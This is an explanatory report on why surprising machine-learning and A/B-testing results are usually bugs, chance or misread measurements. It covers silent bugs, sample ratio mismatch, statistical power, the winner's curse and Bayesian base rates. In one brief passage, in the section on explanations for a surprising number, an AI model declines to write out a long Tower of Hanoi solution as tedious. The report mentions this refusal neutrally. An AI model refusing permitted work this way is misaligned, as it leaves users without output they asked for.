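# Distrusting surprising results in machine learning: why a striking finding is often a bug, and how to check it

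## The advice, and why machine learning needs it

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. An automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program does roughly what its makers want. Most research in the field is experimental, meaning that someone changes the data, the model or the training procedure and measures what happens. Experienced researchers warn newcomers that a surprising result, one the researcher thought unlikely beforehand, is most likely caused by a mistake somewhere in the experiment. They advise looking for the mistake before trying to explain the result.

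Leo Gao, who has done research at OpenAI, wrote that a shocking or surprising result in one's own work is "80% likely to be a bug until proven otherwise". This was in a list of lessons he posted on the forum LessWrong, partly for people early in their careers. Neel Nanda ran a team at Google DeepMind working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand models from their internal workings. He says in *Case study*, an essay on how to write a paper, that he has supervised more than 20 papers. In a guide for people who want to enter interpretability research, last updated in September 2025, he wrote: "The more exciting a result is, the more likely it is to be false."

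The two statements overlap, but Gao's covers only bugs in one's own experiments. Nanda's also covers other people's results, and results that are false for reasons other than faulty code. He has estimated that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. Excitement also differs from surprise, since a very dull number can be very surprising. Neither man offers data. Gao's 80% is a practitioner's guess, and Nanda argues in general terms that most true results are unexciting, while a fair number of false ones are exciting. Outside machine learning, the same suspicion is known as Twyman's law, which says that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong.

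### What an experiment consists of

A model starts out as a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model examples, measures how wrong its predictions are (the loss), and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are numbered units often a few characters long, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

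A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, researchers test it on held-out test data, which was not used in training. For language models, a program called an evaluation harness usually runs the test. It gives the model the questions, reads the answers and computes a score, often the percentage correct. The score means little alone, so researchers compare it with a baseline's, where the baseline is the simpler or unmodified system that the new method has to beat.

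Chance affects the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and the words a language model picks when it answers. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so running the same code with the same seed should give the same result twice. A different seed will give a somewhat different score.

Each of these steps is code or data that somebody prepared, and a fault in any of them can change the final score.

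### Faults that raise no alarm

When ordinary software breaks, the programmer usually finds out. If a function receives text where it needs a number, or two lists that should match have different lengths, the program stops with an error message. Programmers also write unit tests, which run a small piece of code on an input whose correct output they already know. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) explains that these safeguards give little protection in machine learning because "neural net training fails silently". Even when every line of code is valid, the lines can be put together wrongly, and the program can still run to the end, reduce the loss and produce a score.

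In this report, a silent bug is an error in code, data or configuration that changes a result without stopping the program or raising a warning.

Two of Karpathy's examples show how a network can train despite a bug. In the first, a programmer adds mirror images of the training pictures to get more data but forgets to mirror the labels, which might record where an object is in each picture. The network can still work pretty well, because it can lower the loss by learning to recognise the mirrored pictures and flip its answers for them. In the second, a programmer building a model that predicts the next item in a sequence miscounts by one position, so the model receives the item it has to predict as input. The model will then reach a very low loss by copying that item, and will have learned almost nothing about prediction.

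Silent bugs can raise or lower a score. In Karpathy's experience, a misconfigured network will usually train but "silently work a bit worse". Unit tests help less than one would hope, partly because the fault often lies in how correct pieces fit together, and partly because the experiment is run to find out a result that nobody knows in advance.

A bug can do much more damage than slightly lowering a score. One reader who answered Gao's list, half a year into teaching himself machine learning, admitted that he had set up the attention mechanism wrongly in several experiments and concluded that it didn't do much. Attention lets a language model draw on earlier tokens, and it is central to how these models work.

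Evaluation code is no safer than training code. In *do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter (2025) calls the code that researchers use to run evaluations and analyse results "almost certainly buggy". Reiter studies computer-generated text and took part in ReproHum, a project on whether other people can reproduce published evaluations in that field. The project's members found two systems with identical performance. The tie wasn't exciting, but it was surprising, because two different systems should hardly ever tie exactly. They investigated and found a bug in the step that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation.

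Machine learning also has plenty of obvious failures, and they don't go away with practice. In *leogao's shortform*, a running thread of notes, Gao describes a beginner struggling to install the software that drives the graphics chips, and an experienced researcher tracking down why the numbers in a training run became invalid halfway through. He once assumed he would outgrow this sort of work, but now thinks anyone doing new research will always spend most of their time on it. Those failures at least stop the run or produce visible errors. With a silent bug, the only sign is often a number that somebody didn't expect, which is why the advice focuses on surprising results.

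### Four explanations for one number

A surprising number may come from a bug, from chance, from accurately measuring something other than what the researcher had in mind, or from a real effect.

The tie that the ReproHum members found is a clear case of a bug, but chance can also produce a misleading result when nothing in the experiment is broken. A new method might beat its baseline by two points with one seed and lose by one point with the next, and a researcher who ran only the first seed would report an improvement. Karpathy recommends always fixing the seed, which makes a run repeatable and so easier to debug. It also makes a lucky score repeatable, so getting the same score again with that seed doesn't rule out luck.

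Misreading a sound measurement is harder to guard against. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, and with ten discs the shortest solution has 1,023 moves. A language model may score zero when asked to write out every move even if it can write an algorithm that solves the puzzle. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, declined this task as "extremely tedious and error prone", though its reply showed that it could write the algorithm. A harness that recorded a zero for that reply would be working correctly, but reading the zero as inability would be a mistake. The essay *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* takes its title from this kind of error and treats it as the usual condition of experiments.

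Another reader of Gao's list wanted to widen the 80% to include results that follow from random-matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers. The suggestion was presumably half a joke, but the mistake is a real one. A pattern in a network's weights can be measured correctly and look like a discovery, yet need no explanation because a table of random numbers of the same size would show it too.

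Sometimes a surprising result is real. Karpathy once accidentally left a model training over the winter break, and when he came back in January it had reached the state of the art. He concluded that networks keep improving for an unintuitively long time, well after people are tempted to stop training them.

The advice is to check for bugs before considering the other explanations. Gao writes that a researcher gets to think about how theory fits the data only after ruling out bugs, and that even then a hidden bug may remain. Bugs come first partly because they are common, but also because a bug corrupts the evidence that would settle the other questions. Rerunning the experiment with five seeds is a fair test for chance, but if the code is faulty, all five runs may share the fault, and the result will look replicated. Thinking carefully about what a number means is also wasted effort if the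 program computed it wrongly.

The order between bugs and chance probably doesn't need to be strict, and few people treat it that way. A rerun with a new seed can take a minute on a small model, while a proper reading of the code takes an afternoon, so it makes sense to start with the rerun. Theorising has to wait until after both. The 80% is also not a reason to throw a result away, since it leaves one chance in five for everything else, and "until proven otherwise" means the estimate should change as the checks come in. Gao says that he now treats experiments mostly as a way to convince himself that a claim is correct, and that running 20 of them for each one in the finished paper feels reasonable to him.

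### What a mentor adds

None of this helps a researcher who doesn't notice that a number is odd. Students in a physics class who measure the acceleration of a falling ball as 7 metres per second squared know they have made a mistake, because the textbook gives 9.8. *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* uses the physics class to argue that an experimenter either already knows the result, and learns nothing from measuring it, or is probably measuring something unintended. That choice is too stark, because a researcher who doesn't know the exact result can still know roughly what to expect, for instance that it should be better than guessing and not far from what similar models have scored. This rough knowledge is enough to expose many bugs, and it leaves plenty to find out.

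The essay *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* describes machine learning as a field with a lot of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working and seldom write down. Junior researchers have little of this knowledge, and it includes much of what researchers know about which values to expect. A paper reports a method's final score but rarely mentions what the score would be if the harness were broken.

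Suppose a student removes half the layers of a language model, the successive stages through which it processes text, and gives the full and cut-down models a multiple-choice test of 1,000 questions with four options each. The full model gets 253 right and the cut-down one 251, so she tells her supervisor that half of the model does nothing. He asks how many she would get right by guessing and what score the developers report for the full model. The answers are about 250 and 62%. The unaltered model is therefore scoring some 37 points below its published result, and the comparison can't show whether the layers matter. She checks the test code and finds that it compares each answer with the key for the following question. After she fixes it, the full model gets 618 right and the cut-down one 334, so removing the layers does greatly reduce accuracy.

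The supervisor in this story had not read any of her code. He knew what score guessing would give with four options, and he had a rough idea of what a model of that size should score, an expectation that takes time to develop. Nanda sorts research skills by how long feedback takes to arrive, and he puts spotting and fixing subtle bugs among those where it takes days or weeks. Feedback is slower still for noticing that a sound-looking result doesn't support the claim. Nanda lists criticism of results among the main things a mentor provides, because the person who did the work is too close to it. He recalls that when he began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting could make.

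Someone without a supervisor can build up some of the same knowledge alone. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, predicting the methods and key results, and then reading on to compare. He proposes this as general training in research judgement, but it also gives the reader a growing collection of numbers and of wrong guesses about them, which is most of what the supervisor relied on.

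## Twyman's law, from television audiences to website experiments

Twyman's law is named after Tony Twyman, who spent more than fifty years measuring British television and radio audiences. He read mathematics at Cambridge and later taught experimental psychology at Birkbeck College in London. According to Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2014), he was a director of Attwood Statistics, which set up the first audience measurement service for commercial television. From 1967 until he retired in 2010, he advised the bodies that oversaw the television ratings.

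Ratings come out every week, so people who work with them learn what a normal figure looks like. Suppose a programme's audience appears to double from one Tuesday to the next. Viewers rarely change their habits that fast, but a faulty meter or a processing mistake can easily double a number. Errors therefore cause more changes of that size than viewers do, which is the basis of Twyman's law.

Twyman apparently never put his law in writing, according to *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020), a chapter in a handbook on website experiments by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu. Several versions circulate, and without an original it is hard to tell which came first or when the saying first appeared in print. Kohavi usually quotes the one about figures that look interesting or different. In another version, the stranger the data look, the more likely it is that a mistake produced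 them. This version is more useful in practice because it gives a reason to check a 55% rise much more carefully than a 5% one.

Kohavi did a lot to turn the saying into a working procedure. From 2006 he headed a Microsoft project to build a shared system for running experiments on the company's products. By 2019 more than 15 product groups used the system, including Bing, Office and Windows, according to ExP Platform, the project's website.

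### How an A/B test works

An A/B test is a randomised experiment on the users of a website. Software randomly assigns each visitor to the current version of a page (the control) or a changed version (the treatment), and shows them the same version on later visits. It records what visitors do and computes a metric for each group, such as revenue per user or click-through rate (the percentage who click). Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. If their metrics differ by more than chance would explain, the change to the page is the likely cause.

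Analysts account for chance with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the change had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, recommend that every company also run A/A tests continuously, and call these tests their most useful tool for finding faults. In an A/A test both groups see the same page, so about 5% of tests should come out significant by chance. If many more do, something in the system is broken.

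Large platforms could turn the saying into a procedure because they run so many tests. Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). Many of these are tests of small changes to the same products, measured with the same metrics, so analysts can look up how big an effect normally is. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, effects rarely exceed 0.3%. Airbnb ran 250 experiments on its search ranking over a year and a half, and the average successful one raised the share of visitors who booked by 0.3%.

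A record like that lets a team measure how surprising a new result is. In an example from Kohavi's slides for *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, the metric is sessions per user, roughly how often people come back to Bing. Thousands of past tests suggest that effects on it follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A 2% improvement in a new test is eight standard deviations above zero. On that curve, a rise so large would occur less than once in a trillion tests, so the team should look for a bug. The trillion figure isn't reliable, because a few thousand tests can't establish how often the rarest successes happen, but a bug would still be the more likely explanation if the true figure were one in ten thousand.

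Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, recalls invoking Twyman's law many times when colleagues at Microsoft and Airbnb presented extreme results. "Probably 9 out of 10 times", he writes, they found a problem that invalidated the result. This is close to Leo Gao's 80%, and it is also a recollection with no published count. The estimate covers results that looked extreme to someone who had seen tens of thousands of tests, and the problems may not all have been bugs.

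### Counting the users

One of the easiest checks on an A/B test uses only the number of users in each group. If the design calls for an even split and the groups differ in size by more than chance would plausibly explain, the test has a sample ratio mismatch, and analysts shouldn't trust its result until they know why.

A few missing users matter because they are seldom a random selection. Suppose a new page loads so slowly that people with poor connections give up before the software counts them. The remaining users have better connections and perhaps more money, so the page may appear to raise sales. If the control group has 100,000 people and the treatment group has 98,000, the split is about 50.5 to 49.5, which most people would accept. The check would flag it, because chance produces a gap that wide in fewer than one in 100,000 tests.

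A paper by Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2023, supplies a much larger mismatch. They claimed that rounded shapes on web pages make people click more. In one of their studies, Google's advertising system showed people either a curved or a sharp-angled version of an advertisement. The design called for an even split of impressions, meaning showings of the advertisement. The curved version received 65,495 and the sharp-angled version 83,331. The check goes as follows:

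1. Add the two counts to get the total, 148,826.
2. Halve the total, since the design was 50:50. Each version should have received about 74,413 impressions.
3. Subtract to find how far each count is from that figure. The answer is 8,918.
4. Work out how far chance usually moves the count. For *n* independent coin tosses the standard deviation is √(*n* × 0.5 × 0.5), which here is about 193.
5. Divide 8,918 by 193. The result, called a z-score, is about 46.

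A z-score beyond 2 in either direction comes up by chance about 5% of the time. A team that checks every test needs a stricter limit, perhaps one in a thousand, or it will spend too much time on false alarms. Kohavi and colleagues put the probability of a z-score of 46 arising by chance at about one in 10⁴⁶⁰.

The calculation treats every impression as independent, which can inflate the z-score because one person may see the same advertisement many times. If each person had seen it ten times, the z-score would drop to about 15, still far too large to explain by chance.

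Google's system is designed to show an advertisement to people who are likely to click on it, so the mismatch did not come from a bug. The system may have chosen different audiences for the two versions, and Biswas, Abell and Chacko had themselves written that the assignment wasn't random. Any difference in clicks could therefore reflect who saw each advertisement, so the study can't isolate the effect of the shape.

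### A 55% rise from 919 visits

Another study in the same paper was a proper A/B test, which compared square and rounded elements on a start-up's website by counting clicks on a "Contact Us" button. The square version got 32 clicks from 445 visits (7.19%), and the rounded version got 53 clicks from 474 visits (11.18%). That is a relative rise of 55%, with a p-value of 0.037.

People who run such tests for a living found the 55% result very hard to believe. Before any replication had reported results, Kohavi's group polled practitioners on LinkedIn about the effect they expected from rounded corners. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten tests, the median guess was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%. These were volunteers with no record of accurate forecasting, so the poll is weak evidence about the effect of rounded corners, but it shows how far 55% was from their ordinary experience.

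Kohavi and colleagues then ran three much larger tests, one on the website of the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando and two on the Norwegian shopping sites Obs and Obs-BYGG. They fixed the length of each test in advance, and none had a sample ratio mismatch.

| Test | Sample | Click rate, square | Click rate, rounded | Relative rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 919 visits | 7.19% | 11.18% | 55% | 0.037 |
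| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 47.13% | 47.21% | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG | 2.25 million users | 5.43% | 5.45% | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs | 1.95 million users | 10.07% | 10.14% | 0.73% | 0.09 |

None of the three rises is statistically significant. Pooling them gives an estimated rise of 0.21%, with a p-value of 0.08. A tiny real effect is still possible, because even the SeaWorld test had only about a 39% chance of detecting a rise as small as 0.21%.

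The replications differed from the original test. The Norwegian sites changed only the add-to-cart button, from round to square. The start-up's website no longer exists, so nobody can repeat the original test. The shape of a contact button could conceivably matter more on a small company's site, but 85 clicks would be the only evidence for an effect as large as 55%.

Nobody has found a bug in the original A/B test. The counting check gives no cause for alarm either, since a split of 445 to 474 has a z-score of about 1. What the test lacked was statistical power, the probability of getting a significant result when an effect of a given size really exists. A common rule for the number of users needed in each group, assuming the usual 0.05 threshold and 80% power, is

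*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the measurement and δ is the smallest difference the experimenter wants to be able to detect. For a click rate of 7.19%, the variance is 0.0719 × 0.9281, or about 0.067. A relative rise of 2%, already large by the standards of such tests, is a difference of only 0.00144. Each group then needs about 516,000 users, more than a thousand times what the original study had.

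With groups of 445 and 474 visits, the test had about a 3% chance of detecting a true 2% rise. If corners made no difference, luck would still produce a significant rise 2.5% of the time. A significant result therefore barely helps distinguish a 2% effect from no effect. It would also greatly exaggerate a 2% effect, because only a very large measured difference can reach significance in so small a sample. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

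A test can pass the counting check and still be far too small. Kohavi examined a test in which Optimizely, a company that sells A/B testing software, changed a button on its own site from "Get started" to "Watch a demo" and measured 75% more clicks. The groups had 22,208 and 22,129 visitors, even enough to pass the check, but each would have needed about 688,000 to detect a 5% rise. Kohavi also noticed that the company's page still had the old wording, which would be odd if the company believed in the 75% gain.

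### Faults in assignment and logging

The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, also tested rounded corners, on the box that asks readers for donations. The test showed a 15% fall in donations. Staff thought this implausibly large and contacted an outside statistician, who noticed in the testing software's output that the groups were unbalanced. Half the data should have come from the rounded version throughout the test, but its share had drifted between 50% and 100%. The cause was a silent bug, either in how the software assigned readers or in how it recorded them. Kohavi and colleagues retell the story from *Active Statistics*, a book by Andrew Gelman and Aki Vehtari.

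If the share of visitors sent to each version changes during an experiment, the results can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose that on Monday 1,000 people see each version and 20 in each group donate. On Tuesday a bug sends all 2,000 visitors to the rounded version, and only 20 donate because Tuesday is a poor day for donations. Over the two days, the donation rate is 2% for the square version and 1.33% for the rounded one. The rounded box appears to lower the donation rate by a third, even though its shape had no effect on anyone.

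Wikimedia's staff had no more reason than Biswas and his co-authors to expect a large effect from rounded corners. They treated the size of the number as a reason to look for a fault, and found one. The 55% estimate also deserved suspicion, but a search for bugs in that study would probably have found nothing. Only larger tests could show how far off the estimate was.

Logging bugs can also produce surprising results. Many websites record a click by having the browser request a tiny invisible image, called a web beacon, from a server. If the browser leaves for the next page too quickly, the request may never arrive and the click goes uncounted. Kohavi and colleagues' 2012 paper includes a test in which engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. The code slowed the site slightly, which normally puts people off, yet measured clicks went up. Lost beacons are enough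 to explain the increase. The new code held the browser on the page a little longer, which gave more requests time to arrive, so the server would count more clicks even if nobody clicked more often.

Logging can also be correct while the product is broken. A bug in another Bing experiment gave users very poor search results, and the number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% while revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Both increases were real. People searched again because the first results were useless, and they clicked on advertisements because those were now the most relevant things on the page. An engineer who checked only the logging would have found no error and might have recommended keeping the broken version.

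### What carries over to machine learning

The counting check also works in machine learning, where it is stricter. When a researcher compares two models on the same 1,000 questions, each model should have exactly 1,000 scored answers, because the count doesn't depend on chance. If the evaluation harness dropped 40 of one model's answers because they were too long, it may have dropped the hardest questions, and the comparison is unfair in the same way as a web test that loses users with slow connections. A researcher can also run the equivalent of an A/A test by training the unmodified system twice with different seeds and measuring how far apart the scores are.

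Kohavi (2022) advises rerunning a surprising test and combining the results. A busy website can do this because it gets new visitors every day. Machine learning projects can follow the same advice only when they can afford to, and repeating a large training run may cost more than is left in the budget.

The record of past effects is the hardest part to copy, and few machine learning laboratories appear to keep one comparable to Bing's. Bing can measure sessions per user in the same way for thousands of tests. In machine learning, the model, the data and the metric often all change from one project to the next, so it isn't obvious which earlier experiments to compare a new result with. Published papers are a poor substitute because they mostly report successes, while Microsoft's archive includes the failures. In the 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested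 at the company improved the metric they were meant to improve. Large real gains are probably also more common in a young field than on a mature website, so a limit copied from Bing would flag too many results.

A researcher who gets a ten-point gain from a small change therefore usually can't work out how many standard deviations that is from normal, and relies on memory instead, often a supervisor's. A laboratory could do better by recording the expected and measured results of every experiment, including abandoned ones, and noting which surprises turned out to be bugs. After a few hundred entries, it could replace Gao's 80% with a figure from its own records.

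## How base rates turn surprise into suspicion

Gao's 80% and Kohavi's nine in ten are both personal estimates, but the argument behind them is a short piece of probability that anyone can check. It rests on Bayes' rule, which tells you how far to revise a belief when new evidence comes in. Suppose A and B are competing explanations of a result. Then

odds of A against B after the result = odds before it × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true)

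The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours A. The odds before the result come from base rates, which are how often each explanation is true in comparable experiments. An explanation that is rarely true needs a large likelihood ratio to become more probable than its rival. Researchers can easily consider only the likelihood ratio ("this number would be very odd if my method didn't work") and forget the base rates.

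### The false positive risk

Chance is the easiest rival explanation to deal with, because the experimenter decides in advance how often it may produce a significant result. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the change had no effect, so it can't be the probability that a result came from chance. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) quotes books and software vendors that make this mistake. They are describing the false positive risk, which is the probability that there is no real effect, given that the result is statistically significant.

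Let π be the share of all tests in which the change does nothing. A fraction α of those tests come out significant anyway. Where the change does work, a fraction 1 − β (the power) come out significant. Flukes therefore make up απ of all tests and genuine successes make up (1 − β)(1 − π), so

false positive risk = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π))

Kohavi and his co-authors set α to 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05 because they count only improvements, and half of all false positives are declines.

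If a company runs 1,000 tests with 80% power and 10% of its ideas work, 80 of the 100 good ideas will show a significant improvement. About 22 of the 900 useless ideas (2.5%) will also show one by chance, so 22% of the roughly 102 apparent winners are flukes. At a company where a third of ideas work, the same calculation gives 267 genuine winners and 17 flukes, a risk of about 6%. The difference in risk comes entirely from the base rate, and both companies could be using the same software and the same threshold.

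| Source of the success rate | Ideas that work | Risk at 80% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's search team | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |
| Netflix, Booking.com and Google Ads | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

Low statistical power raises the risk that a positive result is false, because the test detects fewer real effects but produces false positives at the same rate. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a much-cited 2005 paper, applied the same reasoning to medical research.

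These figures are averages over all significant results, and a result that only just reaches significance deserves less trust than the average. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, considers a test with 78% power and an effect that has an even chance beforehand of being real. The risk of a false positive is 6% over all results with a p-value of 0.05 or less, but 26% for a result with a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. If the effect had only a 10% chance beforehand of being real, these risks rise to 36% and 76%. When the effect is real and the test is powerful, the p-value is usually far below 0.05, so a borderline value is only about three times as likely with a real effect as without one. The rounded-corner study's p-value of 0.037 was close to this borderline.

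The formula also assumes that the experimenter fixed the length of the test beforehand. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) estimates that about 73% of experimenters stopped their tests just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among tests stopped this way, the share of false discoveries rose from 33% to 40%.

### The 337% landing page

In December 2021 GuessTheTest, a website that publishes A/B test case studies, asked its readers which of two landing pages had raised conversions by 337%. (A conversion is a visitor doing what the site wants, such as buying something.) Over 35 days, the old page converted 3 of 82 visitors and the new one 12 of 75, a difference with a p-value of 0.009.

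Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculated the power of this test for a 10% improvement, which would already be a very good outcome for a single change. Detecting one reliably would take 41,642 visitors per group. With about 80 per group, the power was 3%. Even if a third of such ideas work, the false positive risk is then

0.025 × 0.67 / (0.025 × 0.67 + 0.03 × 0.33) ≈ 63%

With a success rate of 10%, the risk would be 88%. As in the rounded-corner test, the risk is so high because a significant improvement is barely more likely with a real effect (3%) than without one (2.5%). The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so a significant result lowers the chance that the page made no difference from 67% to just 63%.

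A reader objected in the paper's margin that this calculation has little to do with the experiment, because if the true improvement were 337%, 36 visitors per group would have been enough, and the test had more than twice that. His arithmetic is right. GuessTheTest had reported an "observed power" of 97%, meaning the power to detect an effect as large as the measured one. But observed power depends only on the p-value and the threshold, so every significant result has an observed power above 50%, even if it is a fluke. Kohavi answered that the experimenter has to choose a plausible effect before the test, and that in his experience effects above 5% are rare.

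The disagreement is about how common such large effects are. He and his co-authors had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a change improve conversions by close to 337%. If one redesign in ten quadrupled conversions, the results from the same 157 visitors would be decent evidence of a real effect. If the old page had a broken order form, a real rise of 337% would be quite possible, and the 63% would be the wrong figure to use.

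### The winner's curse

Even if the effect is real, the winner's curse makes its measured size in a small test likely to be too large. In the rounded-corner test, a measured rise had to be about 47% or more to reach significance. If rounding the corners truly raised clicks by 2%, every significant rise would be at least 23 times the true size. Kohavi and colleagues put the average exaggeration at about 28 times. About two in five significant results would also have the wrong sign, showing a fall in clicks instead of a rise. In a test with 80% power, the average exaggeration is only about 12%.

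*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large tests of four popular design changes, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. Rounded buttons are one of the four changes, so the eight tests presumably include some of the replications already described. All eight estimated effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Vermeer and colleagues think low power (below 50%) in many of the earlier tests is a more likely explanation than real effects that hold only under certain conditions.

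Something similar may happen in research on language software. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared 513 published scores with those other people got when they repeated the work. Only 14% of the pairs matched. Among 436 repeats that didn't match, 59% scored worse than the original. The review leaves open why this happens in repeats under the same conditions. Repeats would tend to score worse if researchers published their luckiest scores, for example by reporting the best of several random seeds.

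### The same calculation for bugs

A low p-value gives no protection against a bug. If an evaluation harness marks some wrong answers as right for one model only, a longer test just makes the false improvement more significant. Bugs therefore need a calculation of their own, with a base rate of their own. The inputs below are purely illustrative:

- A silent bug is present in 20% of experiments.
- An experiment with a bug gives a result this strange 20% of the time.
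- An experiment without a bug gives a result this strange 1.25% of the time, through luck or because something surprising is true.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 experiments, 200 have a bug, and 40 of those give a strange result. The other 800 are clean, and 10 of them give a strange result. A researcher who gets one of these 50 strange results should think it 80% likely that her experiment has a bug. The odds of a bug start at 1 to 4. A strange result occurs in 20% of experiments with a bug and 1.25% of clean ones, so the likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 1.25 = 16, which raises the odds to 4 to 1.

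The researcher in this example isn't careless. Four out of five of her experiments have no bug. Most of her bugs leave the results looking ordinary, so anyone who checks only surprising results will miss those 160 experiments. A bug becomes the leading explanation for a result this strange because experiments without bugs so rarely produce one.

The agreement with Gao's figure is not evidence that the figure is right, because these inputs were chosen freely and many others would give a different answer.

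The remaining 20% also includes some results due to chance. If chance produced the strange results in 4 of the 10 clean experiments, only 6 of the 50 (12%) reflect a real effect. Even if a check finds no bug, chance is still a possible explanation.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose the researcher runs a check that catches 80% of the bugs that could produce this result and that clean experiments always pass. Of the 40 buggy experiments with strange results, 8 pass, along with all 10 clean ones. If hers passes, the probability of a bug falls to 8/18, or 44%. Even after debugging turns up nothing, her result is still almost as likely to come from a buggy experiment as from a clean one.

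A second check that independently catches 80% of the remaining bugs lets through 1.6 of the 8 on average. The probability that a result passing both checks comes from a bug is then 1.6/11.6, or 14%. A third check of the same kind would reduce it to 3%.

This calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose the first check is a careful reading of the training code, and the second is a colleague's reading of the same code. The 8 bugs that the first reading missed are mostly ones that nobody can find by reading training code, because they are in the answer key or the scoring program. The colleague may be just as good at finding bugs in general and still catch only 20% of these. That leaves 6.4 buggy experiments and 10 clean ones, so the probability of a bug falls only from 44% to 39%. If the colleague misses all 8 bugs, it stays at 44%.

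She would do better to spend the second hour on a check that could fail for a different reason, such as marking 20 of the model's answers by hand. Even if this catches only half of the remaining bugs, it lowers the probability that the result is a bug to 4/14, or 29%.

### When surprise should not point to a bug

Changing one input at a time shows how far the conclusion depends on each of them.

| Situation | Experiments with a bug | Strange result if there is a bug | Strange result if there is none | Probability of a bug |
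|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 20% | 1.25% | 80% |
| Well-tested pipeline | 2% | 20% | 1.25% | 25% |
| New field, surprises common | 20% | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| Bugs can hardly produce this pattern | 20% | 1% | 1.25% | 17% |
| Far stranger result | 20% | 20% | 0.1% | 98% |

A team that has run the same code for two years, including on problems with known answers, can reasonably think that a surprise is probably not a bug. But the 2% bug rate has to be for the code that produced the result. If the experiment added 30 new lines to the trusted pipeline, the rate for new code applies instead.

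In a young field, or just after a new kind of model has appeared, clean experiments often surprise people because nobody yet knows what to expect. They also often surprise beginners in any field, whose expectations are poor, but beginners write more bugs too. If half of a beginner's experiments have a bug, and 10% of the clean ones and 20% of the buggy ones are surprising, a surprise is still 67% likely to mean a bug.

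People most often forget the case in the fourth row, where bugs produce the pattern less often than clean experiments do, so seeing it lowers the probability of a bug from 20% to 17%. A strange result is evidence of a bug only if bugs produce it more often than clean experiments do. A fault in the scoring code can easily give a useless model an accuracy score of 95%, but it can't make a model print the two prime factors of a 200-digit number, which anyone can confirm by multiplying them. So a researcher should ask *which* bug could have caused exactly this result before she starts reading code at random.

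The last row gives some support to the version of Twyman's law in which stranger data are more likely to be wrong, but only if bugs are as likely to produce the extreme result as the mild one.

### How often research code contains errors

The share of experiments with a bug is the easiest of the three inputs to compare with data, though the best data come from outside machine learning. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on the re-examination of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. About 25% of the studies had coding errors, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages.

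The same project could fully reproduce more than 85% of results by computation. If both figures count papers, at least one paper in ten had a coding error and still reproduced fully. This can happen because faulty code gives the same wrong number every time it runs.

A coding error doesn't necessarily change a paper's conclusion, so the 25% is not a rate of wrong findings. Brodeur et al. (2026), who published the project in *Nature*, reported that 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant, and in the same direction, in robustness checks that varied the analysis. The median effect kept 99% of its published size. But these were finished papers whose authors had good reason to tidy their code, and an experiment that someone wrote this morning has had much less attention. A 20% rate of bugs that matter doesn't look high for that kind of code, but it is a guess.

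Counts of software defects also suggest that bugs are common in research code. *Full Computational Reproducibility in Biological Science* (2016) cites about 0.1 remaining errors per thousand lines for the very best released software and up to 100 times as many for other software, and suggests that research code is likely to be worse. At 10 errors per thousand lines, the higher of those rates, a 2,000-line experiment has about 20 errors. If one error in a hundred affects the result, about 18% of such experiments have at least one that does.

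Some estimates are much worse. *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper about a tool that looks for methodological mistakes in scientific code, cites a 2015 estimate by Soergel that a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis is practically certain to have at least one error that alters its output. If that holds for machine learning too, an experiment almost certainly has a bug, and the useful question would be whether any of its bugs is big enough to explain the surprising result.

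None of these sources measures how often buggy experiments produce strange results, or how often clean ones do. The calculation depends on both rates as much as on the base rate of bugs.

### Whether anyone knows the base rates

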